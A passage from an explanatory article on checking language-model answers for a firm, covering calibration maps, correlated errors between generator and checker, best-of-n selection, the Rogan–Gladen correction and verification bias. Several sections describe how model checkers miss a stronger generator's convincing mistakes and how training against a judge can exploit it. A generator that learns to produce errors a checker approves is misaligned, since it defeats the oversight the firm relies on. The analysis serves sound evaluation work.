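| The question and the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| The question and the full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The checker can infer a good deal about whether an answer is correct from the question alone, because some subjects are hard for most models. Adding the chosen option lets the checker compare it with its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last gain, from adding the full response, to phrasing such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than "4". But the full response also contains the generator's reasoning, so the checker may be catching faulty steps too.

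Removing the generator's name from the version given the question and the chosen option lowered AUROC surprisingly little, from 0.852 to 0.847. The name may be more useful on questions too hard for the checker to answer, where it can rely only on the generator's track record.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Mind the Generation Process*, that a confidence score must be specific to the generating model, unlike a verifier's judgement of quality. They are right about unfinished answers, because they estimate the chance that a half-written answer will end up correct by having the same model complete it many times, and another model might complete it differently. But whether a finished answer is correct does not depend on which model wrote it, so knowing the model gives only a clue about correctness.

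#### The gain for selective verification

With a tolerated error rate of 5% among accepted answers, the general checker also gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of answers accepted) than Llama 3 70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a separate checker.

A firm that can't train a checker can put the generator's past results in the checking model's prompt. Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B the five past questions most similar to the new one, with the generator's responses and whether each was correct. On Gemma 3 27B's answers, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The examples did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B. The method takes about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with an eighth of a second for the trained checker.

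### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The chat format creates a further problem for self-checking. Every message in a chat belongs either to the user or to the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either a user message or an assistant message and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's confidence was when the answer appeared as its own. The first four rows are averages over six open models.

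| Questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The difference in stated percentages varied widely between models. On multiple-choice MMLU, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

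Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which requires no training. On multiple-choice MLLU this lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked for confidence. But they asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and lower confidence could have reduced ECE without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence also remained too high, totaling between 135% and 243% across the four options when it should add up to 100%.

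The change is easy enough to be worth trying, but a firm that makes it needs to refit its calibration map and threshold. The format can also distort comparisons between checkers. An outside checker normally receives the answer in the user's message, so a generator that grades its own answer in the original chat is at a disadvantage unrelated to its knowledge. This doesn't explain the results of Xiao and colleagues, who gave every checker the response in the same form.

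### Scoring answers with another model's probabilities

When a service withholds its model's token probabilities, a firm can run the finished answer through an open model and use the probabilities that this model assigns to the text. Researchers call this surrogate scoring. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) reported that probabilities from Llama models could be a better guide to whether a GPT model's answer was correct than the confidence the GPT model stated.

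When another model wrote the answer, the level of the checking model's scores shifts, because the checking model might have worded the answer differently. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured this shift by scoring 11,020 answers from Llama 3.1 8B with three models. Perplexity in the table is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a higher value means the text was less probable under the scoring model.

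| Scoring model | Perplexity | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the generator | 4.19 | −0.411 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, same family | 5.25 | −0.395 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, different family | 6.20 | −0.396 |

The generator's figure corresponds to a mean token probability of about 0.24, and Qwen's to about 0.16. If a firm had set a threshold of 0.20 using the generator's probabilities, a typical answer would pass before the switch to Qwen and fail after it. But the relation between perplexity and correctness hardly changed, so an accountant who checks the answers with the highest perplexity first would lose little by switching.

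Lee and colleagues used the probabilities to choose the best of five answers to the same question, after adjusting for how closely each answer followed the worked examples in the prompt. The chosen answers were right 52% to 54% of the time with all three scorers, compared with 44% for a random choice. A shift that affects all five answers equally does not change which one is chosen. Selective verification compares answers to different questions, where the shift may vary. The correlation of −0.40 includes comparisons across questions, but it pools six kinds of task and may partly reflect that some tasks have both higher perplexity and more errors.

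### When two models make the same mistake

An outside checker is most useful when it gets right what the generator got wrong. If both models have learned the same outdated allowance, the checker will give the wrong answer a high score, and that answer will go out without being verified.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions about whether an expense is deductible and gets 200 wrong. A second model answers the same questions, and the firm verifies every answer where the two disagree. Each question has only two possible answers, so the models agree whenever both are wrong. The table compares three possible second models.

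| Second model | Accuracy | Generator's errors it repeats | Answers to verify | Errors found | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent errors | 80% | 40 | 320 | 160 | 5.9% |
| B: correlated errors | 80% | 120 | 160 | 80 | 14.3% |
| C: more accurate, correlated errors | 90% | 90 | 120 | 110 | 10.2% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B misses three times as many of the generator's errors. B also looks more reassuring because it agrees with the generator on 84% of the answers, compared with 68% for A. If an undetected error costs 20 and a check costs 2, the firm should verify any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. It can therefore accept the answers A agrees with, 94.1% of which are right, but should verify those B agrees with, because only 85.7% are right.

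For two models with the same error rate e and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the error rate among the answers they agree on is

[e² + ρe(1 − e)] / [1 − 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)].

With e = 0.2, this gives 5.9% for ρ = 0 and 14.3% for ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it gives 20%, the generator's own error rate, so the second model adds nothing.

Real models' errors are far from independent. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Two equally accurate models with independent errors would reach 80% only if each was right about 89% of the time (or 11%), which is unlikely for small models answering from memory. However, two models that are both wrong can still give different answers, and that disagreement would alert the firm.

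*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a checker from another company helps less than one might expect.

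In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted their measure of similarity for accuracy, because two very accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. They too found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable, and that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A firm that uses a judge's scores to choose its generator could therefore end up with the model whose errors that judge is least able to detect.

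If the verifier is a language model that repeats 60% of the generator's errors, it catches at most 40% of them. Training the verifier on correctness labels can partly offset this, because the labels come from neither model. For example, if most models in past records got a certain kind of inheritance question wrong, a trained verifier can give answers to such questions low scores even though it would make the same mistake itself.

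### Choosing a checker

Capability is the first thing to look for in a checking model, because it had the largest and most consistent effects in these experiments. Xiao and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, after training, correctly predicted whether its own answers were right 69% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B did so for the smaller model's answers 83% of the time. Having a model check its own answers makes sense mainly when no stronger model is available, or when the cost of running a second model matters more than the errors it would find.

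How much independence helps depends on how many answers the firm can check. With 120 checks, model C in the example finds 110 errors and model A finds about 60, since half of A's disagreements are false alarms. With 320 checks, A finds 160, while C finds about 130 if the firm spends the remaining 200 checks at random on the answers where C agreed. A firm should therefore prefer the more accurate checker if it can verify only a few answers, and give more weight to independence if it can verify many. This is consistent with *Verify when Uncertain*, which found that a second model improved hallucination detection even when it was weaker than the generator.

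To measure independence, the firm needs a random sample of verified answers. If 200 answers have an error rate of 20%, about 40 are wrong, and the firm can count how many of those each candidate checker scores above the threshold. If one checker scores 10 of the 40 above the threshold and another scores 20, the first is probably the better choice, although the uncertainty on each share is about seven or eight percentage points. The sample has to be random because checking only low-scoring answers would leave out the errors that the current checker misses.

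The choice of checking method also depends on how many verified answers a firm has from past work. With several thousand, even from a mix of generators, it can train a small general checker that may outperform a much larger model's own confidence. With a few hundred, it can include the most similar past cases in a strong model's prompt. With only a few dozen, it should use them to recalibrate the best available checker.

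## When a new generator feeds the same checker

Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the checker approves 810 correct answers and 30 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so 96% of its approvals are right. If a new generator answers the same questions but is right only 50% of the time, the same checker approves 450 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, so only 75% of its approvals are right.

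Rejections, by contrast, become more reliable. With the first generator, 70 of the 160 rejected answers are wrong, so an accountant who reviews them finds more false alarms than errors. With the second, 350 of the 400 rejected answers are wrong.

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it approves, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The example keeps both fixed, so it is a case of label shift, and the odds formula for label shift gives the same 75%. A firm could use this formula for every model update if the new generator's mistakes were as easy to spot as the old one's.

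### Better generators make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used fifteen language models as both generators and checkers on about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each checker received a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and judged whether the solution was correct. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3 32B. Nearly every checker rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger, while the share of correct solutions accepted rose slightly. The comparison covered only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the drop in rejections doesn't simply reflect stronger generators failing on harder problems.

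The likely reason is that weak generators contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong generator that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from that mistake and produce a tidy but wrong solution. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the output of stronger generators.

The table shows how such a drop could affect a firm. The specificities are measured, and the other inputs are assumed: 1,000 answers, a sensitivity of 0.9, and a new generator that makes half as many errors as the old one.

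| | Old generator | New generator, specificity still 0.68 | New generator, specificity 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Approved answers | 668 | 784 | 886 |
| Wrong answers approved | 128 | 64 | 166 |
| Accuracy of approved answers | 81% | 92% | 81% |
| Rejected answers | 332 | 216 | 114 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 272 | 136 | 34 |

After the update, undetected errors rise from 128 to 166, whereas a firm that assumed a fixed specificity would expect them to halve to 64. Reviewing the rejected answers also becomes inefficient, because the accountant finds 34 errors in 114 answers, and 114 picked at random would contain about 23.

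As problems got harder, the checkers approved fewer correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues observed that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A firm that gives a stronger generator harder work could therefore see both more wrongful rejections and more missed errors.

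GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B shrank as the generators got stronger, because both missed most of the errors. Both checkers are now old, and a current model would presumably catch many of the mistakes they missed. But current generators also make different mistakes, so a new checker's specificity is worth measuring again at each update.

### Citation checkers and the source of the error

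How often more recent models catch a mistake also depends on who made it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that decide whether a bibliography entry is valid. The benchmark has 2,526 entries, some real and others invented or altered. The table shows the share of bad entries that each of three language models caught in one part of the benchmark without looking anything up.

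| Source of the bad entry | Entries | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 46 | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| Real entries with altered details | 410 | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Templates mixing real and invented details | 60 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| A language model | 90 | 66% | 73% | 72% |

All three models did worst on the entries in the last row, nearly all of which GPT-5.1 wrote. This suggests that those entries are harder to catch in general, rather than that GPT-5.1 has a blind spot for its own work.

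Kim and colleagues also used citations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced for an earlier study, in which people checked every citation by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of GPT-3.5's bad citations and 58% of GPT-4's. A program that looks up citations in databases caught 99% and 84%, respectively.

A change in the mix of errors can explain a drop of this size even if the checker's accuracy on each type of error stays the same. Sonnet caught 96% of citations to works that don't exist, but only 18% of citations to real works with the wrong authors (two of eleven). If nine in ten bad citations are to works that don't exist, its specificity is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.88, but if only half are, it falls to 0.57. GPT-4 invented fewer works than GPT-3.5 and more often attached the wrong authors to real ones.

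An old checker may also raise many false alarms when a newer generator cites newer work. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid entries in the main set, which mostly covers papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of valid entries from 2024 and 2025, after its training data ended. The rate barely changed for two Claude models with later training data.

The opening arithmetic applies here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of bad entries and wrongly flagged 5% of valid ones. In the benchmark, where 54% of entries are bad, about 92% of its flags were right. If 2% of entries were bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers, only 16% of its flags would be right at the same catch and false-flag rates.

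Raising a confidence threshold would not remove those false alarms for every model. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2 had a median confidence of 0.95 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

A firm may not even be able to keep its checker unchanged. The share of valid entries that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, although Kim and colleagues requested the model by the same name. An update to the service behind a checker can therefore look like a change in the generator. The firm could distinguish the two by rerunning the checker on a few hundred old answers.

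Training a checker on varied generators may help, since the general checker from Xiao and colleagues stayed well calibrated on two new ones.

### Estimating the new generator's accuracy

A firm that knows its checker's error rates can estimate a new generator's accuracy without verifying any of its answers. Let θ be the accuracy, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and p the share of answers that the checker approves. Approvals consist of correct answers that pass and wrong answers that slip through:

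p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that approves wrong answers as often as correct ones. In the opening example, J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. An approval rate of 84% therefore gives an accuracy of (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.9, and a rate of 60% gives 0.5.

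Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers. They add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the checker's error rates as well as in the approval rate. The estimate has a variance of approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of answers the checker has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of verified wrong and correct answers used to measure its error rates.

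The formula shows that the correction can give a less precise estimate than verifying the same number of answers directly. With the same checker, a generator with an accuracy of 0.5, 100 verified answers of each kind and an unlimited number of graded ones, the 95% interval is about ±0.09. If the firm ignored the checker and had an accountant verify 200 of the new generator's answers instead, the interval would be ±0.07.

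Lee and colleagues work out when the correction needs fewer labels than direct verification. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' replies, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark. With a weaker checker, the correction saves labels only if the firm reuses the same error rates for several generators.

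Lee and colleagues state that reusing the checker's measured sensitivity and specificity on new answers requires both to stay the same, though the accuracy of the answers may change. In their simulations, the correction stayed unbiased when the accuracy of the verified answers ranged from 25% to 75% and the accuracy of the new ones was 50%. However, the simulations kept the checker's error rates fixed, and the experiments with stronger generators show that these rates often change.

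### What a shared correction does to a comparison

Let q₁′ and q₀′ be the checker's true sensitivity and specificity on the new generator's answers. If the firm uses the old rates, its estimate is off by

[θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J.

The numerator is the change in the approval rate caused by the checker's changed behaviour. The formula treats it as a change in accuracy and divides it by J, so the error is larger when the checker is worse. In the table of 1,000 answers, specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 and the new generator was 80% accurate. J was 0.58 on the old answers, so the estimate is too high by 0.2 × 0.51 / 0.58 = 0.18. The firm would conclude that the new generator was 98% accurate, although the raw approval rate of 89% was closer to the true 80%.

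*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any estimator that shares error rates between generators in this way has the same 1/J problem. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

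| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference in accuracy | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Difference in approval rates | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| After a shared correction | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| After separate corrections | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
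| PPI++ | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model by about 5 points, but the shared correction made it look 33 points worse. The approval rates already ranked the two models in the wrong order, and a shared correction cannot fix that. The difference between the two corrected estimates is the difference in approval rates divided by J. The biology figures imply a J of about 0.38, the value for Qwen's answers, so dividing by it enlarges the gap and keeps its sign.

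Measuring the error rates separately for each generator removed most of this bias, but with a J of 0.09 the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did better, although its interval in biology missed the true difference. It starts from the accuracy of the generator's verified answers and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference in approval rate between all the generator's answers and the verified ones. When the judge is poor, the multiple is close to zero, so the method relies on the verified answers.

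Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator and the difference between the two values before trusting any corrected comparison. A large difference is a good reason to reject a shared correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. Comparing J also requires verified answers from both generators, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

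### Testing each generator before trusting the scores

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only approvals and rejections, but many checkers return a score, which the firm may already correct with a calibration map. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes keeping the old map for a new generator only after testing it on a small sample of that generator's answers.

They took 4,961 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena and generated a response to each with five set-ups, which they call policies:

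- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which served as the old generator
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a model told to give confusing, low-quality responses.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, scored every response, and the experiment tested whether its scores could predict quality scores from GPT-5, which cost about sixteen times as much per response. GPT-5 stood in for human reviewers, so the experiment could not detect any bias the two models share.

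Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on the old generator's responses, using isotonic regression. A second version first combined the judge's score with the length of the response, because language-model judges often favour long answers whatever their quality. The method ordered 94.4% of pairs of policies correctly with length included and 91.8% without it, compared with 90.9% for raw scores. Correction mattered more for the estimates of average quality than for the ordering. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals computed from raw scores never contained the true average. With the map, and with intervals that allowed for uncertainty in it, about 95% did, excluding the deliberately unhelpful policy.

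The test for a new policy uses residuals. If Y is the true outcome of a response and f its corrected score, the residual is Y − f, and

average Y − average f = average residual.

The corrected scores therefore give the right average for a policy exactly when its mean residual is zero. The firm verifies a random sample of the new policy's responses, calculates their mean residual and tests whether it differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the test shows a difference, the firm should fit a new map or stop reporting absolute quality for that policy.

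Three policies passed: the new seed, the new system prompt and the larger model. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the old map made its responses look much better than they were. All five policies received the same prompts, so monitoring only the inputs would not have revealed the failure. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average.

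A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If each answer is scored as correct or incorrect and accuracy is about 80%, the mean residual of 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.04, and the test would miss a real shift of 0.05 three times out of four. A firm should check whether the largest shift inside the interval around the mean residual would change its decisions.

Reweighting the old generator's responses to imitate the new policies did not work. Even after Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights, this method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The effective sample size seemed adequate, at more than 80%, but the old generator seldom wrote the kind of text that the new policies typically write. Afrin and Shihab's weights were misleading in the same way.

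#### A map and an error-rate correction assume opposite things

Reusing a calibration map for a new generator assumes that answers with a given score are right as often as they were for the old one. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead assumes that the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the two generators differ in accuracy, a checker that only approves or rejects can satisfy both assumptions only if it makes no errors.

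Landesberg and Narayan compared their map with the Rogan–Gladen estimate on pairs of responses, where the judge had to predict which one people preferred. They varied the share of labelled pairs in which people preferred the first response, and kept that share at about 51% in the test set. The map's estimate was 0.14 too low when the labelled share was 30%, and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.007 of the truth on average. When the shares matched, the map was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032, because it used the judge's whole score and not just its verdict.

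So the error-rate correction suits a new generator that makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one, but more or less often. The map suits a new generator that is about as accurate as the old one at every score. A firm rarely knows in advance which kind of generator it has bought, but if it has labels from the new generator, the mean residual can reveal either problem.

#### Why an average of zero is not enough

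A mean residual of zero shows that the scores are right on average, while selective verification relies on them at particular values. In terms of the scores,

mean residual = Σ (share of answers with score s) × (accuracy at s − s).

Calibration requires every term to be zero, but the mean residual is also zero when positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose a new generator writes 1,000 answers. Half score 0.95, and 85% of those are right. The other half score 0.65, and 75% of those are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the mean residual is zero. If the firm accepts answers scored above 0.9, it expects 25 errors among them and gets 75.

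A stronger generator could plausibly produce this pattern by getting more of the doubtful questions right, which raises accuracy at low scores, and by writing its remaining mistakes more convincingly, which lowers accuracy at high scores.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual within each tenth of the score range when a firm needs more than an overall average. This takes many more labels, since 200 verified answers leave only 20 in each tenth, and the standard error of each mean is then about 0.09. A firm with a fixed threshold can instead use most of its labels on answers that score above it.

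### When answers are chosen for their scores

Many systems generate several answers to each question and keep the one the checker scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*. This amounts to another change of generator because the kept answers, though they come from the same model, are selected for their high scores.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 tax questions are on familiar topics. The generator answers 90% of these correctly, and those answers get a high score. The rest are wrong and get a low score. The other 200 questions concern a new law that the generator has never seen. All its answers to them are wrong, but one in ten is convincing enough to get a high score. With one answer per question, 740 answers get a high score and 720 of those are right, so a high score of 0.97 is calibrated. The table shows what happens when the system samples more answers per question and keeps a high-scoring one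 if there is one.

| Answers sampled per question | High-scoring answers kept | Wrong answers among them | Accuracy of high-scoring answers | Accuracy of all kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 20 | 97% | 72% |
| 4 | 869 | 69 | 92% | 80% |
| 16 | 963 | 163 | 83% | 80% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 80% |

Sampling more answers raises the share of correct outputs from 72% to 80%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first four samples. After that, extra samples only give the generator more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. On the unfamiliar questions, the chance of at least one such answer among n samples is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one sample and 81% for sixteen.

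With one sample per question, a firm that verifies every low-scoring answer makes 260 checks and misses 20 errors. If a check costs 1 and a missed error costs 20, the total is 660. With 64 samples, no answer gets a low score, so the firm checks nothing and misses 200 errors, at a cost of 4,000. The firm is worse off with the improved generator because it still trusts high scores as much as before.

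Choosing by score does harm here because high-scoring answers are not equally likely to be right on every question. The 97% is an average over familiar questions, where a high-scoring answer is always right, and unfamiliar ones, where it is always wrong. Most familiar questions had a high-scoring answer from the start, so the questions that gain one through extra sampling are mainly unfamiliar ones, where it is wrong.

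Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of filtering improves accuracy by sampling 64 solutions per problem and keeping those that GPT-4o approved. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, the gap in accuracy between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. The strongest generators gained much less, because GPT-4o rejected few of their errors. Gains were also small on the hardest problems, whether GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 7B did the filtering. These results measure the accuracy of the approved solutions, not how far confidence scores rise above it. They suggest that filtering removes the fewest errors when the generator is strong or the problem is hard, which is when a firm might be most tempted to sample more.

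Choosing among generators by their scores has a similar effect. Suppose ten generators are equally good, and the checker overrates or underrates each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The generator with the highest average score will look about 4.6 points better than it is. Landesberg and Narayan warn that this "winner's curse" can arise when a team compares many policies.

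Training a generator to score well with the checker can make convincing mistakes more common, rather than just picking out the ones that occur anyway. If the checker favours long answers, for example, training will tend to produce longer ones. A calibration map that includes length can correct for that, but developers can make such corrections only for weaknesses they already know about. The −0.31 shift doesn't show how large the effect of training might be, because Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful policy was a model instructed to write badly, not one trained against the judge.

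The firm should therefore verify a random sample of the answers it would deliver after sampling and selection, and refit its map on those. In the example with 64 samples per question, checking 50 of these answers would find about ten errors, whereas scores of 0.97 imply one or two. The firm would have to refit a map fitted on single answers each time it changed the number of samples, even if the generator and checker stayed the same.

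## What selective checking hides

Selective verification shows whether outputs are correct only for those that already looked doubtful. Suppose an accountant checks the 1,000 lowest-scoring of a firm's 10,000 answers, and the firm accepts the other 9,000, all scored 0.99. If 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, 90 errors get through. If 4% are wrong, 360 do. At a loss of 20 per error, the extra errors lose the firm 5,400, more than five times the cost of the 1,000 checks. But the accountant finds the same number of errors, say 600, in both cases.

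Refitting the calibration map on the accountant's labels doesn't help. Suppose half of the verified answers had a score of 0.2 and half a score of 0.6, and both scores were calibrated. A Platt map fitted to these labels leaves every score unchanged, so it predicts 90 errors among the accepted answers. Isotonic regression has no labels above 0.6, and the usual software maps every higher score to 0.6, so 0.99 becomes 0.6 and the prediction is 3,600 errors. Both maps fit the verified answers perfectly, but they have to extrapolate to the accepted ones, so their predictions there depend on the formula rather than on evidence.

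*MARGIN* (2026) measured a related effect in a system that chooses among several models. When the system's calibrator learned only from the results of the most confident model on each problem, expected calibration error (ECE) across all the models' answers was 30 to 34 percentage points higher than when it learned from every model's results.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. A biopsy can establish whether a man has prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors recommend one only if his prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers therefore know little about cancer in men below the threshold. If they calculate the test's accuracy only from men who had biopsies, they leave out most of the cancers that the test missed. The resulting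 distortion in the test's measured accuracy is called *verification bias*.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that takes the rate of disease among verified patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. The tax firm can use this method if the accountant also checks 300 of the accepted answers, picked at random. If 12 of them are wrong, the firm would estimate that 4% of all accepted answers are wrong.

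| | Low-scoring answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Verified | 1,000 | 300 |
| Errors found | 600 | 12 |
| Estimated errors in total | 600 | 360 |

Among the verified answers alone, 600 of the 612 errors had low scores, so the checker seems to have flagged 98% of all errors. After the correction, the figure is 62.5% (600 of 960). Corrections can also be large in medicine. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, correction lowered the estimated share of breast cancers that a needle test detects from 97% to 86%.

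The correction assumes that the verified patients with a given test result are representative of everyone with that result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this fails when doctors also use other information to decide whom to verify. If they order biopsies for men with low PSA who have symptoms, the cancer rate in those men will overstate the rate in other men with low PSA. A firm would make the same mistake if it estimated the error rate of accepted answers from the ones the accountant checked because they looked odd, or from the ones clients complained about.

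Even a representative sample can contain too few errors for a precise estimate. In the PSA paper's simulations, the available corrections were inadequate when the test missed few cases. If the accountant had found 3 errors in the sample of 300 accepted answers, the 95% interval for the total number of errors among all accepted answers would run from about 19 to 260, and the share of errors with low scores could be from 70% to 97%.

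Machine learning researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when researchers have recorded every relevant variable. With a fixed threshold, for example, the firm knows why each answer went unchecked, but it has no labels from the accepted answers to reweight.

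### Giving every answer a chance of being checked

The remedy is to verify every answer with some known probability above zero. Let π_i be that probability for answer i, let ξ_i be 1 if the accountant checks the answer and 0 otherwise, and let e_i be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate for n answers is

(1/n) × Σ ξ_i e_i / π_i.

This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If a wrong answer has a 1 in 30 chance of being checked, it counts as 30 errors when the accountant finds it and as none otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is right on average however bad the confidence scores are. In the example, every low-scoring answer is checked and each accepted one has a 1 in 30 chance of being checked, so the estimate is 600 + 12 × 30 = 960 errors, or 9.6%.

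Small checking probabilities make the estimate noisy. If the firm decides independently whether to check each answer, every wrong answer adds (1 − π_i)/π_i to the variance of the estimated number of errors, where π_i is the probability that the answer is checked. With 360 errors, each checked with probability 1/30, the standard deviation is about 102. At 1/300 it is about 328, nearly as large as the number of errors.

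The noise is worst when the firm bases the probabilities directly on overconfident scores. If it checks each answer with a probability of one minus its score, an answer scored 0.999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, and an error the accountant finds there counts as 1,000 errors. Most samples will contain no such error and give an estimate that is too low, while a few will include one and give an estimate that is far too high. Setting a minimum probability prevents this, since with a minimum of 1/30, for example, no error can count as more than 30.

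### How many random checks

In a random audit of 300 accepted answers, the firm should expect about 3 errors if the true rate is 1% and 12 if it is 4%. If it treats seven or more errors as a warning, it will get a false alarm about 3% of the time at the lower rate and miss the higher rate about 4% of the time. With only 100 checks and a warning at three or more errors, it will get a false alarm about 8% of the time and miss the higher rate about 23% of the time. A sample of 300 is almost as informative about 90,000 accepted answers as about 9,000.

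If the accountant finds no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. This comes from solving (1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the error rate e. For n checks without an error, the limit is about 3/n.

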